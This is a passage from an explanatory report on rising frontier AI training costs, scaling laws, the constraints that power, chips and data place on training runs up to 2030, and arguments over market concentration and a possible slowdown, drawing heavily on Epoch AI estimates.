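# How rising training costs and limits on chips and data could shape frontier AI

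## What goes into a frontier model and why its cost is rising

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Few companies can build one, and the largest include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. The computing used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Chips provide more computing for the money each year, but that improvement is far slower, so training costs keep rising. Whether costs can continue to rise, and who could still afford them, depends on how developers make these models and what they buy to do it.

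### From raw text to a working model

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, divides training into two main stages.

Pretraining comes first. Developers gather text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and train the model on billions or trillions of examples. With text, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage. The training program compares this prediction with the actual fragment, then shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.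 The result is a base model, which has a broad store of information but makes a poor assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples from the field that interests them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, and the training program rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. The reward can be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check that the answer is right or the code works.

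Inference is the running of a trained model to answer requests, and its cost grows with use. The line between training and inference has been less clear since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and they need extra computing both in training and in use. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the best scores on the group's capabilities index have risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. The capability gained from a given amount of computing therefore depends on the stage at which a developer uses it, a point Epoch AI has also made about policies that count computing alone.

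### Chips, power, data and staff

Most of the money goes on chips and the buildings that house them. The common unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million of them. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and servers make up 60% of its total cost of ownership. The most expensive part of a chip is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. It now accounts for 63% of component costs, up from 52% in early 2024.

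Power affects the schedule more than the cost, since a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over time in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows that capacity growing from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing capacity grew faster, about 17-fold to the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million H100 chips, because newer chips do more work per watt.

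Data differs from other inputs because developers cannot simply buy more of it. They want clean data, meaning good-quality, human-made text that they can lawfully use and that contains no unlabelled AI output. They supplement it with synthetic data, which AI models generate or rewrite.

Staff choose the data, write the training code and decide which ideas to try. Their pay is high but no longer close to the largest cost at a leading company. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and $1.7 billion on personnel, with more than half of the personnel spending in shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, citing the company's stock-market filing). A company still needs both researchers and chips, because researchers come up with the experiments worth running and need chips to find out which ideas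 work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. On that formula, doubling research computing alone speeds progress by about 37%, and doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress.

### Why equal steps need multiplied budgets

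Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart based on Epoch AI's database, counts both pretraining and fine-tuning. Its highest estimate in December 2026 was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Our World in Data says about half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest leading models, so a larger run may well exist.

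Developers pay for so many operations because the return on them is unusually predictable. During pretraining they track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Researchers at OpenAI, and later at DeepMind, trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. This regularity is the scaling law:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

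The loss *L* falls towards a floor, *L*∞, as a power of the training compute *C*. No amount of compute can bring the loss below that floor, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The constants *a* and α come from fitting the curve to experiments.

Progress is expensive because the exponent α is small. If a developer multiplies compute by a factor of *k*, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by a factor of *k* to the power α. With an illustrative α of 0.15, halving the gap takes 2 to the power 1/0.15, or about 100, times the compute. Halving it again takes another hundredfold increase, to 10,000 times the original amount, and removes only half as much loss as the first halving. A developer who wants steady proportional gains has to multiply the budget each year, not just add a fixed sum to it.

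The law describes prediction error, and nobody has an equally reliable formula for how useful a model with a given loss will be. It also holds for a given set of methods, and methods improve. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining in two models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such improvements have greatly reduced the compute needed for a given level of capability, but frontier developers have kept increasing their training compute instead of using the savings to spend less. Finding the improvements also takes compute, and Barnett found that the amount needed doubles each year among those that required significant resources.

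### Three meanings of "what it cost"

The quoted cost of a model is often that of the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, the developer experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. R&D compute covers all of this and the final run. Total spending also includes inference, staff, marketing and other expenses.

The Chinese developer MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, is one of the few companies for which figures are available for final training runs, R&D compute and total spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts its R&D compute at $141 million. It estimates that final runs took 22.6% of that, or about $32 million, based on the computing MiniMax's models probably required and the rental price of chips. Epoch AI gives total expenses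 of $314 million for the first nine months of 2025. So for every dollar MiniMax spent on final runs for its released models, it spent about $4.40 on R&D compute and nearly $10 in all. These ratios are rough because Denain and Wu assign the R&D compute figure to the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI's breakdown gives almost the same amount, $142 million, for nine months.

The final run's share was even smaller at OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only about a tenth of that going to the final runs of released models. Inference cost roughly another $2 billion. The cost of a final run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of staying at the frontier, which also includes failed experiments.

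### How fast the bill grows

Epoch AI's dashboard, in its version of 5 November 2026, gives these rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | no start date given |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |

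Simple arithmetic links the top three growth rates. The cost of a run is the compute it needs divided by the compute a dollar buys, as long as utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, stays the same. Each year, the compute needed grows by a factor of 5 and the compute a dollar buys by only 1.49, so the cost should grow by a factor of about 3.4, close to the 3.5 that Epoch AI reports. In the illustration above, where halving the gap took 100 times the compute, current trends would supply that compute in just under three years, at about 32 times the cost.

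The rates cover different periods, so their close match is a check on the figures rather than a derivation of them. The chip figure is also an average. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate new spending. A training run that uses five times as much compute as an earlier one costs five times as much if performance per dollar stays flat, but two and a half times as much if it doubles.

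The estimated growth rate of training compute also depends on which models are counted. In data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute had grown about 4× a year at the frontier of all AI since 2018, and about 5× a year for the largest language models after mid-2020. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of three. Not every new model follows the trend, either. OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5. Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception, and it used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

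Company-wide spending has risen at a similar pace. Anthropic's spending on compute, including inference, rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

### Imitators and the three views

An imitator is a developer that cheaply matches what frontier models could do earlier by learning from the leaders' models, publications or outputs. It can skip many failed experiments because others have already shown what works, and it can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Denain and Wu reasoned that a follower should therefore spend a larger share of its R&D compute on final training runs. In their figures, MiniMax fitted this pattern and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, did not, but a sample of three companies is too small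 to show much. Many imitators release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Any firm with suitable chips can then sell access to the model, and the original developer cannot withdraw it.

Observers draw three different conclusions from these trends. Some expect growth to continue among a few developers, because each step still pays off for those who can afford it and is too expensive for the rest. Others expect growth in training to slow before or around 2030. One reason, shown in the table, is that training compute has been growing faster than the supply of new chips, which is possible only while the leading developers take a larger share of the world's chips or train for longer. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing and the five largest developers together probably used less than half, so they still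 had room to increase their share. A third group expects cheap copies to take most of the market, leaving the leading developers with too little revenue to cover the cost of discovery. These outcomes can overlap, because losing revenue to copies could itself cause the slowdown.

The disagreement depends on a few factual questions. One is how much training costs, since most published figures are outsiders' estimates. Another is whether customers and lenders will cover bills that more than triple each year. Chips, memory, power and clean data may run short before money does. The prospects of cheap copies depend on how close an imitator can get to the frontier, how soon, and with what fraction of the leaders' R&D compute.

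## The view that growth continues in the hands of a few developers

The developers with the most popular models have attracted enough revenue and funding to pay for the next increase in training compute, and no known physical limit rules out further growth before about 2030. As compute grows, so does the cost of a training run, which could leave few developers able to compete. The evidence that growth can continue is fairly good, but it is less clear that high costs alone will limit frontier development to a few companies.

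### Four limits on a training run in 2030

The most detailed search for a physical limit is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and quadrupling that every year for six years would bring it to about 2 × 10²⁹. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and the increase is comparable to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that supplies of power, chips and data would allow, and the largest that could finish in a reasonable time.

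Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. With networking and cooling, each chip needs about 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes divide the power needed by 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

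A single site might supply 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. A company could also spread a training run over several states, because distant data centres need to exchange results only once for each batch of training data. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts in 2024, and Epoch AI thought this could reach 90, with 30 available for AI. If the best-supplied company held a third of that 30 and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts. Because growth rates were uncertain, the estimates ranged from 2 to 45 gigawatts.

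The limit on chips came from high-bandwidth memory and from packaging, the step that joins this memory to the processor. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. Its middle estimate was that about 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for the largest training run, after subtracting chips held by rival developers and chips used for inference. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need only about 20 million.

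To turn data into compute, Epoch AI used two rules of thumb. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, and the most efficient use of compute is about 20 tokens per parameter. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, the compute is therefore

$$C = 6ND = 6 \cdot \frac{D}{20} \cdot D = 0.3\,D^2$$

The indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens of text. Because training compute rises with the square of the data, that text would support a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, somewhat short of the target. Epoch AI raised its estimate by including images and video but left out synthetic data.

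Latency, the minimum time each training step takes, sets a more distant limit. A model's layers work one after another. The training program has to pass each batch of data forward through all the layers and then back before it can update the parameters and start the next batch. Adding chips makes it possible to process larger batches, but it does not remove this sequence. The shortest possible run lasts

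$$T_{\min} = \frac{D}{B} \times n \times t$$

where *B* is the number of tokens in a batch, *n* the number of layers and *t* the minimum time per layer for both passes. Larger models have more layers and need more data, so *T* grows. Developers can increase *B*, but beyond a certain size a larger batch adds little to what the model learns from it.

| Limit | Assumed for 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
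|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | batches that grow with the model | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI considered these limits together and judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first constraint, followed by chips. The chips and buildings would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay for them.

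### How the forecast has held up

Training compute has stayed close to the projected line. Two years of fourfold growth from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives 8 × 10²⁶, a little less than the 9.4 × 10²⁶ estimated for GPT-6 Astra. But growth was uneven. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that the leading runs of 2024, including the one for GPT-4.5, may already have reached 3 × 10²⁶, so compute has only tripled since then. According to the newsletter Transformer, companies were reportedly gaining too little from larger pretraining runs by late 2024, and GPT-4.5's poor reception seemed to confirm this. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, developers would need to increase training compute about 3.8× a year from GPT-6 Astra's level.

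Epoch AI's assumptions about chips have held. It expected production to grow by 30% to 100% a year and new chips to become 44% faster each year, so the total computing power of new chips would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI also expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to be the bottlenecks, and its *Data Insights* reports that they were in 2025. If one developer could obtain a fifth of the world's chips, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require a world stock of about 100 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, so the stock would have to grow by less than 40% a year.

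The study's allowance of 30 gigawatts for all AI data centres in the United States in 2030 now looks cautious. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, and an internal OpenAI forecast in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Some of this forecast capacity may be abroad. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, chip efficiency has also improved faster than the study assumed, by roughly 40% a year instead of 28%.

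The study's assumption that a developer would put 80% of its computing into one run fits the evidence least well. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 took only about 7% of its spending on R&D compute and inference. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the 80% applies to the period of the run and the 7% to a whole year. Still, a developer that wants 20 million chips for a final run will need many more for experiments and customers. The physical supply for a very large run looks more secure than it did in 2024, but the developer would therefore have to be larger than the study implied.

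Epoch AI's follow-up, *AI in 2030*, again found that growth could continue to 2030. It said the most credible causes of a change in the trend were a shift in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which could speed growth up.

### Why high costs favour a few firms

The economic argument for concentration rests on how a developer's costs divide between making a model and serving it. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, described a large fixed cost for chips, data and staff, a smaller one for adapting the model to particular uses, and a low cost for each request. If *F* is the fixed cost, *q* the number of users and *c* the cost of serving one of them, the average cost per user is

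$$AC(q) = \frac{F}{q} + c$$

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and $50 a year to serve to each user. To recover its costs in the first year, a developer with 10 million users would need $1,050 from each, while one with 500 million would need $70. A newcomer with an equally good model but few users cannot match the larger firm's price without heavy losses. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than several could. Vipra and Korinek found that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly.

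Vipra and Korinek gave further reasons to expect only a few developers at the frontier. One model can check computer code and plan holidays, so a developer can spread its fixed cost over many industries. Early leaders also secure scarce chips and engineers, and users' conversations can become training data that improves the next model. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, where developers need fewer chips and less specialised staff.

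Some of these forces now look weaker than others. Reasoning models use extra compute for each answer, so serving another user is no longer as cheap as proponents of the argument assumed. Learning from use may not matter much either. The revised version of *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) notes that user data is not the main source of improvement, and cites work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that such learning can favour lagging firms if each additional batch of data adds much less than the one before.

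Each developer must still pay a fixed cost to stay at the frontier, and that cost is rising. Call it *F*, and let *M* be the amount customers pay in total above the cost of serving them. At most *M*/*F* developers of equal size can then break even. If *F* triples in a year, *M* has to triple too, or the market will support fewer firms. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear which would rise faster. Anthropic's revenue, at least, has kept pace so far, rising from an annualised $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

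Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, estimated when a training run would cost more than companies could pay. The report, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, started with an estimated cost of $50 million for GPT-4's final training run in 2022. Training compute was doubling every 7 months and the amount of compute a dollar buys was doubling every 25.2 months, so the cost of a run was doubling every 9.7 months. Scharre also calculated a slower path, in which the doubling time lengthens by a month and a half each year.

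| Year | Cost of final run, constant growth | Cost of final run, slowing growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $280 million | $220 million |
| 2027 | $3.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 2030 | $50 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 2033 | $600 billion | $12 billion |
| 2036 | $8 trillion | $30 billion |

Scharre assumed that a large company could spend at most tens of billions of dollars a year on training. If costs kept growing at a constant rate, they would reach that limit in the late 2020s, and only governments could spend much more. If growth slowed, companies could afford the rising costs into the mid-2030s. Scharre expected these costs to turn the frontier into an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers.

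Older capabilities would still spread quickly. The compute needed for a given level of performance was halving every 8.4 months as methods improved, and compute was getting cheaper. Together, these trends halve the cost of matching an existing model about every six months and cut it roughly a thousandfold in five years. On this projection, a model as good as GPT-4 would cost $4 million to train in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. Matching a frontier model that cost $10 billion in 2028 would cost $160 million three years later.

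Both parts of the projection have proved cautious. Anthropic's compute bill of almost $40 billion a year includes inference, but it suggests that the ceiling on private spending is higher than Scharre assumed. Capabilities have also spread faster than Scharre expected, which was that developers without access to the best chips, such as those in China, would follow two to three years behind the frontier. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. That comparison covers only one field, and Scharre assumed that followers would train their own models without copying the leaders' outputs.

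### How much of the world's computing the leaders use

At the end of 2025, the five leading developers probably used less than half of the industry's chips, a smaller share than might be expected if high costs had already concentrated the industry. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents, or 20% to 30% of those in operation. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's total, but they also used their chips for cloud customers and for the systems that choose advertisements and posts. Their frontier AI divisions may have used about 15% of the total. The combined estimate for the five developers is tentative, partly because nobody knows exactly how many of the chips sold were already running.

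Much of the rest went to smaller language-model developers, to inference on open-weight models, and to other kinds of AI in fields such as biology and robotics. These users do not necessarily compete at the frontier, so the leaders can have a small share of all chips and still account for a large share of frontier development. Few organisations can build on the leaders' scale. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

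The leaders' share is also rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. Anthropic's was probably growing even faster. In an illustrative scenario from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world total triples. Their combined share reaches about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five.

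As long as the leading developers grow faster than the chip industry, their growth concentrates chips in their hands. Once they hold most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as the total supply.

### Whether a lead can last

The main objection is that a high entry price keeps out only those who cannot pay it. To hold a market, a firm also needs a lead that rivals cannot quickly close. Korinek and Vipra revised their own account on this point. In September 2023 they described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people choose the better of two answers. On the same leaderboard, OpenAI's best model had only about a 55% chance of beating Google DeepMind's. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

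This kind of competition also undermines economies of scale. When products are nearly interchangeable, rivals undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving a customer, leaving nothing to repay the fixed cost. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs.

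Korinek and Vipra replied that fierce competition can be a stage on the way to concentration. Many online platform markets went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before one or a few companies came to dominate. There were early signs of a similar shake-out in 2024, when Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired away key people from the smaller developers Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai. The later evidence from xAI is mixed. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, but it was also expanding Colossus 2 for its own use.

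They also described an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with better internal models uses them to build the next generation faster. Its lead would then widen, unless further progress became harder too quickly. Developers are using AI more in their own research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. But this doesn't show how much faster the researchers make progress, and rivals have coding agents too.

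A few developers could stay at the frontier even if none of them keeps the lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep overtaking one another as long as others cannot catch up. Scharre expected wealthy developers to keep their advantage over others by training ever larger models, however quickly older capabilities spread. Developers can recover the cost of these models only if customers pay enough for the newest one before a cheaper one becomes good enough. If a rival model that customers accept as a substitute arrives after 6 or 7 months, a developer has about half a year to earn back most of what it spent.

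## The view that growth in training will slow by about 2030

Growth in training compute could slow long before it reaches a physical limit. Even if developers can get the chips and power for much larger runs, each expansion may take longer to build than the last and earn less per dollar spent. Whether AI would then improve more slowly depends on how far better software can replace extra computing.

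### Longer waits for each step

In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that growth in developers' computing power would slow as lead times, the periods between planning a new model and putting it into use, got longer. Lead times used to be negligible because developers could rent enough chips within days. As projects grow, they have to wait for chip deliveries, then for new buildings and power plants, and eventually for new chip factories.

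| What the project requires | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

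The estimates come mostly from past projects. Machines for a chip factory take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then need time to install them and bring production up to standard. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, expected to spend about three years building its factory in Arizona, and permits can add years more. Overall, each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to a project.

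Edelman and Ho expected investors to pay for a smaller increase, perhaps tenfold, and see what the resulting models earned before paying for the next. Investors could in principle pay for a thousandfold increase at once, but it would cost about $10 trillion, based on the nearly $10 billion already spent on hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre, and nobody knows what it would earn. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

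Longer waits then lower the growth rate directly. If each round of investment multiplies a developer's computing by *k* and takes *T* years, computing grows each year by a factor of

$$g = k^{1/T}$$

If each tenfold increase in training takes three years, the growth rate is about 2.2× a year. The rate falls to 1.8× if each increase takes four years, and to 1.6× if it takes five.

Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025 and that this was growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. When they allowed for lengthening lead times, the date moved to about 2035. The size of this delay depends heavily on the lead time in 2025. Suppose growth falls in inverse proportion to the lead time. If the lead time was one year in 2025, an extra year doubles it and the delay is about five years. If it was already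 two and a half years, as the table suggests for a company of OpenAI's size, an extra year slows growth less and the delay is only about two years.

Some projects also move much faster than the table implies. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money to build. A company can start a new project before an earlier one pays off. There was little sign of a slowdown by late 2026, when Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing about fourfold a year.

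The lead-time argument applies to a developer's total computing power, not to any one training run. Edelman and Ho thought developers could keep increasing training compute 5× a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of that total. But this would leave fewer chips for experiments or customers.

### What a slowdown would do to capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later AI would reach certain capabilities if growth in compute slowed. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months.

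The forecast starts with two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. Algorithms improve faster when developers use more experimental compute *E*, and λ measures how much the extra experiments help. Because the constant β is positive, further improvements become harder to find as *A* rises.

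Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E* to the power λ divided by *A* to the power β. That ratio settles at a constant value only when its top and bottom grow at the same rate, which means that algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments take fixed shares of R&D compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is then

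$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_R$$

where *g* with the subscript *R* is the growth rate of R&D compute, and ε is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. As long as ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A slowdown therefore hurts twice, through smaller training runs and through slower improvement in algorithms.

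Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Under those projections, AI would succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

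Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Training methods barely changed within each family, so differences in performance came mainly from compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line, with some flattening among the largest models. If that flattening is real, the delays are longer, and week-long tasks at 50% success would slip by seven years instead of two. Two families are weak evidence for a forecast that runs into the 2030s, and Whitfill and colleagues did not consider it decisive.

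The more contestable assumption is in the second equation, where algorithms improve only through experiments and researchers play no part. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledged that this rules out a runaway acceleration driven by software alone. They also tried a version with human researchers, whose number at OpenAI was growing 1.6× a year. In that version, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, so adding human researchers alone would do little to make up for slower growth in compute. AI systems that do research might do more, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

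### Whether the next step pays

Developers may also choose to slow down because a better model no longer brings in enough extra revenue. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, calculated how fast training expenditure should grow if a developer of large language models (LLMs) wants to maximise profit. Their firm has no competitors. It chooses the number of parameters *n*, the amount of training data *d* and the number of tokens it sells, *t*, to maximise

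$$\pi = p(t,q)\,t - \frac{6nd + 2nt}{E}$$

The first term is revenue, where the price *p* of a token rises with the model's quality *q* and falls as the firm sells more tokens. The second is the cost of training and inference, where *E* is now the number of operations per dollar. Quality improves only if parameters and data increase together, and with diminishing returns.

The result depends on how much more customers will pay for a better model, which Hao and Merrill represented with γ. In their default case (γ = 0), each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price customers will pay. In the most generous case (γ = −1), the price rises linearly with quality.

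For the default case, they showed that the most profitable training expenditure can grow no faster than *a*²*E*, where *a* measures how efficiently the training method uses parameters. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, they assumed that *E* grows 1.37× a year and *a*² grows 3×, which gives a limit of 4.11× a year. They compared this with growth in training compute of 5× a year and concluded that developers were expanding faster than profit would justify. The most generous case allows 7.59× a year. Growth of 5× fits the model only if γ is about −0.77 or lower, which means that customers' willingness to pay rises almost as fast as quality.

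These figures need two corrections. First, the limit applies to dollars, while the 5× is growth in operations. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5× a year, which is within the 4.11× limit. Second, Hao and Merrill overestimated the effect of better algorithms. The threefold improvement means that a model of a given quality needs a third as much compute each year as it did the year before, but the value they used in their formula for quality would cut the compute needed about 39-fold. A threefold cut lowers the limit to about 1.9× a year in the default case and 2.9× in the most generous one. Spending growth of 3.5× a year is therefore still too fast for the model, though for a different reason than Hao and Merrill gave.

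The limit describes how fast the most profitable level of spending rises. A firm that starts well below that level can profitably increase its spending faster until it reaches it, so even a corrected limit would not show that developers are losing money on their latest runs. Hao and Merrill also left out competition, which may lead developers to spend more than a monopolist would to avoid losing customers to a better model, and the possibility that AI speeds up its own improvement.

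Their model is more useful for showing what could end growth. If chips stopped improving, compute and cost would grow at the same rate, and the highest limit, even without the second correction, would drop to 4.66× a year. Growth of 5× a year would then be unprofitable in every case they considered. If developers ran out of new data, better chips would reduce the most profitable amount to spend on training, because the same run would cost less.

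### GPT-5 as a possible first sign

OpenAI probably used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for that of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI having found a cheaper way to improve its models, though a developer that could no longer gain much from larger runs might make the same choice.

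Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models made extra post-training far more valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. For example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could perform equally well with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

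OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required more experiments and training data, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon because Anthropic's models were better than its own at programming. It chose a smaller model and put as much post-training into it as it could.

Epoch AI also noted that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute kept growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. This weakens the case that OpenAI had lost interest in computing, although an 80% increase is small compared with the 3.5× annual growth in the cost of training runs.

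Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra suggests that it did. GPT-5 therefore looks more like a pause in growth than the start of a decline. Developers could also take advantage of cheap post-training only once. Expanding it cost little while it was a hundredth of the training budget, but it was growing so quickly that tripling it would soon cost about as much as tripling the whole budget.

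### Whether better software can replace computing

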